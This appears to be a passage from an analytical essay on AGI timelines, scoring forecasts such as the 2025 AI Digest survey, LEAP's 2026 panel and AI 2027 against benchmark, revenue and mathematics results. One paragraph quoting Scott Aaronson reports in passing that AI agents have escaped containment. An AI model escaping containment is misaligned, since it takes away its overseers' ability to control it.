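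That is closer to a real test than the Automated Coder, since it has a number, a baseline and an outside examiner with access to internal data. The examiner still had to judge how much of the speed-up AI had caused, and the redactions keep the public from checking that judgement. Secrecy may increase, as 17 of 25 leading researchers interviewed in 2025 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most capable coding and research systems for internal use.

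### From automated research to general ability

The AI Futures Model places TED-AI later on the same path as the Superhuman AI Researcher. As research gets faster, effective compute rises, and every other cognitive ability rises with it. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines mostly dispute this step from faster research to other abilities. They can accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still think that other abilities depend on information from outside the laboratory. METR assessed only AI research, so its assessment should not change their minds.

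An AI would learn to guide new drugs through approval partly by finding out which arguments persuade regulators, who may take a year to reply. An automated researcher could invent a better learning algorithm in an afternoon, but the drug-approval AI would still have few replies to learn from. AI research is an unusually favourable case because its experiments run on computers and the results are often easy to score.

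Cotra answers that automated research would produce AI able to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data, including the skills needed for robots and factories. Such an AI might learn enough from a few dozen regulators' replies, as a person can. The disagreement is then about whether fast, computer-based research can solve the problem of learning efficiency. The AI of late 2026 gives some support to both views. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, but the models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work still fell short of an employee.

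*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson found METR's evidence strong for the first stage but only slightly encouraging for the second, where a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so discovering them could require ever larger training runs. Davidson now expects AI to automate its own research sooner and thinks progress is more likely to accelerate afterwards, but that "it could still go either way".

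The 25 researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would develop from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but they also disagreed about whether explosive progress would follow. Twenty of them nevertheless named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Targets that include physical work widen the gap further. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median was 50 years. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build even when the designs are ready, and Lee doubts that AI can do without the people who run them.

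Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 after November's findings, and also reports the views of many sceptics. The two camps could settle part of their dispute before 2030 by agreeing on a test of the disputed step. They could choose several office jobs with slow feedback and little published data, and measure each year how much experience the best AI needs to match a professional. If that amount falls steeply once AI does most AI research, the AI Futures Project's single path looks right. If AI keeps improving at coding and mathematics but needs almost as much experience as before to learn those jobs, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 with TED-AI still many years away.

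## How dated forecasts have scored

It is too early to score most forecasts of AGI because their target years have not arrived. But many of the same forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical discoveries for 2025 and 2026, and those predictions are now becoming checkable.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which LEAP uses for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 7% chance and it happens, the score is

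> (1 − 0.07)² = 0.93² ≈ 0.86.

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

A single score of 0.86 isn't enough to show that someone is a bad forecaster. A person who gives 7% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect about seven to happen, for an average score of 0.065. If twenty happen, the average rises to 0.18 and the forecasts were clearly too low. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts on different subjects, since ten forecasts about mathematics benchmarks may all fail for the same reason.

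For quantities such as revenue, a forecaster can give an 80% interval, a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the answer. Over many questions, a good forecaster's intervals contain the answer about 80% of the time. If they contain it much less often, the forecaster is overconfident.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

The largest public test so far is a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered it (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project reviewed the results together a year later. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) by 2030,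 and 90% by 2040.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
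| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The least accurate was for Cybench, where some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. The most accurate was for FrontierMath, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among responses made before the announcement and about 10% too high among those made after it, and the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

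The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold, when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

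Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for computer security, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, so the median respondent did slightly worse than someone who had said 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show much, but the weapons forecast was a misjudgement. Epoch AI found that respondents had underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training.

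Cotra, who came third out of 421, reports in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. She points out that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

Earlier forecasts gave that view some support. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, scientific publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark progress fairly persistently. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical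 Olympiad in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025.

The oldest large set of forecasts looks better. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In the year after ChatGPT's launch, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the broadest summary of their answers was "just right". But an average can be right even when the individual forecasts are wrong in opposite directions. By that year, AI was writing school essays, earlier than forecast, but could not yet fold laundry, which was taking longer than forecast.

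### Why short and long timelines scored the same

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Across the five benchmarks, the mean score was −0.014 for the 2030 group and +0.059 for the later group, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time, so the result does not show that either group forecast better.

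This comparison covers a narrow range of opinion. Since 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, roughly four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The survey can't show how people who expect it in the 2070s would have scored. The five benchmarks also tend to rise together, so they amount to fewer than five separate tests.

Even with a wider range of people, the forecasting scores might not have differed much. Someone can expect AGI late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores matter little. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could make the same forecasts for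 every benchmark and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

A milestone can settle an argument only if the two sides give it different probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks a short and a long timeline are equally likely to be right, and considers two invented milestones:

| Milestone within two years | Probability on the short timeline | Probability on the long timeline | Observer's belief in the short timeline if it happens | If it doesn't |
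|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 80% on a new benchmark | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| AI runs a firm's accounts for a year without help | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

The benchmark result hardly changes the observer's mind either way. Success at the accounts would nearly settle the question, but failure would not, because even people with short timelines thought success was unlikely so soon.

The same problem arises with forecasts of AGI itself. Cotra gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the world's leading expert in every field by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, Cotra's forecast scores 0.0025 and a sceptic's forecast of 0% scores 0. The difference is too small to matter, even though the two forecasters may expect AGI decades apart.

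### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that events the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, whose panellists include Todd:

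| Measure | Forecast for 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

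Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel did. He forecast a score of 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

Sources differ on the programming result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference. The set is also small. A commenter on the institute's post noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. One more solved problem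 adds almost seven points, so the exact score means little, but models still reached the level experts expected about five years early.

On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR posted a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two groups' forecasts. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of METR's 50% figure, it is now above five hours, and only Todd's forecast remains close. The superforecasters had the highest median of the three groups, so they were not the most pessimistic on every question.

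Scoring these forecasts before the year ends overstates the share that are too low. A forecast for December 2026 can prove too low by July, but nobody can show that it was too high until December is over. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be an overestimate. This bias can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it is a reason not to count misses yet.

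Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to the older, slower trend. He also thought of progress in percentage points, but a score that doubles at a steady rate takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. At one doubling every four months, a model at 2% would gain only two points in the first four months but reach 32% after 16. Anyone who extends the early gains in a straight line will therefore forecast far too low, although the curve has to flatten near 100%.

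Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there has been none. However, most people with short timelines expected the same, so this success doesn't favour either side. Economic data from the next few years may not do much to show which side is right either. In March 2026, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of just 2.5%.

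### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors were in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI Impacts put the question to 1,580 researchers in its 2024 survey, and Todd gives their median as about 2054, slightly later despite another year of progress.

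OpenAI solved one of these problems in September 2026 with its Navier–Stokes proof. The company used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The median researcher had expected the solution to take thirty years, but it took 21 months. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought one of the results, known as Quasi-Riemann, was "complete science fiction".

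Few people predicted this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did so in July 2025, and adds that Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Cotra had been about 80% sure that AI would not be able to write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. She made five such predictions with that confidence and expected one to fail, so a single miss is consistent with her forecast.

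LEAP's panel was closer, but its experts disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the question resolves "yes", the median forecast will score 0.16, the quarter of experts who said 30% or less will score 0.49 or worse, and the quarter who said 81% or more will score 0.04 or better.

Yet that resolution may be years away. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP's research, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a solution from September 2026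 can't qualify before the autumn of 2028. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved earlier.

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027 and now calls the estimate "woefully off". Judged by what happened, it scores 0.86. But if it was his answer to LEAP's question, which had the same deadline, the answer will resolve "no" and the score will be

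> 0.07² ≈ 0.005,

which is nearly perfect. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because he had read the rules and knew that the deadline was almost impossible to meet. Todd's number was a mistaken belief about AI, by his own account, and it will earn almost the same score as Mayland's. LEAP's scores for 2027 will therefore reward people who knew the Clay Institute's procedures, or who underestimated AI.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) adds different conditions, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. In June 2026, its median forecast was December 2035, though from just 17 forecasters. Allowance for slow journals may explain some of the nine years between OpenAI's solution and that date, but surely not most of them.

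Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, compared with a panel median of 20%. His main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or a boast, and he suspected that other panellists had never seen it. Hassabis's estimate was right to within a few months. The press had identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, but a different company solved it.

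### AI 2027, company leaders and the State of AI Report

*AI 2027* is easier to compare with events than most forecasts because its scenario gives monthly details. Its authors estimated in August 2026 that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would come between mid-2027 and early 2028.

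Some things have gone faster than the scenario predicted. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time. The authors think they described the automation of programming in early 2026 well. They wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's main AI projects by mid-2026, and they greatly overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

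Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, which seems fair for its first year and a half. However, its authors graded it themselves and could choose the measures. More importantly, the controversial part of the scenario is still to come. Progress so far at a steady 75% of the predicted pace is little evidence of whether automated research will make AI superintelligent within months.

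AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. The prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 was right. The other four were wrong, and three of those came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

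The score of one in five is not a fair estimate of company leaders' accuracy, because it includes Hinton, who is a researcher, and the site picks attention-grabbing predictions. The site also marks a prediction as "missed" whether it comes true a month late or is decades off. Musk's prediction was plainly wrong, but the verdict on Altman's depends on what it means to join the workforce, since many programmers were handing whole tasks to agents by the end of 2025. Todd allows for lateness and the ledger doesn't, so Todd can call the leaders slightly too optimistic while the ledger marks most of their predictions as missed.

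Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score in the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field. The report graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. That is a success rate of 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether "partly right" earns no credit, half credit or full credit. It then predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Next year's graders will have to choose a definition before they can score that prediction, and under some definitions they could already mark it right.

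### Do beaten benchmarks bring AGI closer?

A sceptic can accept all these results but object that they are weak evidence about general ability, and Epoch AI makes part of this argument itself. RE-Bench was designed to measure how well AI does AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback. Real research involves many simultaneous projects and millions of lines of code, so a high score does not imply that AI can automate it. The review also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models have become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

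Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's second point. It grew faster than either group expected, and customers have little reason to pay for test scores. But a few uses, such as programming, could produce a lot of revenue, and economic statistics still show no large effect.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that in the 2000s even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic would come with events such as AI agents escaping containment and AI solving Millennium Prize Problems. Those events have now happened. Aaronson objects to the "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each achievement afterwards and promise to change their minds at the next one.

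This is a strong reply to anyone who named mathematics as the test and now says it never mattered. It has less force against someone like Cotra, who said before these results that the missing abilities were learning on the job and using long-term memory, and so hasn't changed the test after the fact.

The mathematics results are also better evidence of general ability than benchmark scores, because nobody could have leaked the answers to unsolved problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insight. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and found the solutions deeply creative. Much of mathematicians' best work carries a method into a distant field. But a computer can check each step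 in mathematics, and these results don't show that the same model could manage a hospital ward.

How much a forecaster should change an AGI date depends on the reasons behind it. A forecaster who expected AGI late because AI seemed decades from original mathematics no longer has that reason. There is much less reason to change a date based on doubt that success at checkable problems carries over to ordinary jobs, but forecasters with that doubt should say which jobs AI would have to do, and by when, to settle it.

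### Older predictions of AGI

Only very old forecasts of AGI itself have had time to fail. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions from as far back as the mid-twentieth century and found that the predicted dates tended to cluster 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made. Sarma and colleagues also note this pattern. A date in that range is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

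Anyone who said in 1960, 1980 and 2000 that AGI was 20 years away was wrong each time, and those forecasts contained almost no information about when it would come. Someone who keeps saying "20 years" will eventually be right simply by repeating it.

The collection had fewer than a hundred dated predictions, too few to establish a precise pattern, and many came from people who had chosen to speak publicly about AI. In recent forecasts, AGI also no longer stays a fixed number of years away. The Metaculus median was about fifty years away in 2020 and is now less than four years away. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert still expected AGI in about 24 years, assuming that it arrives this century.
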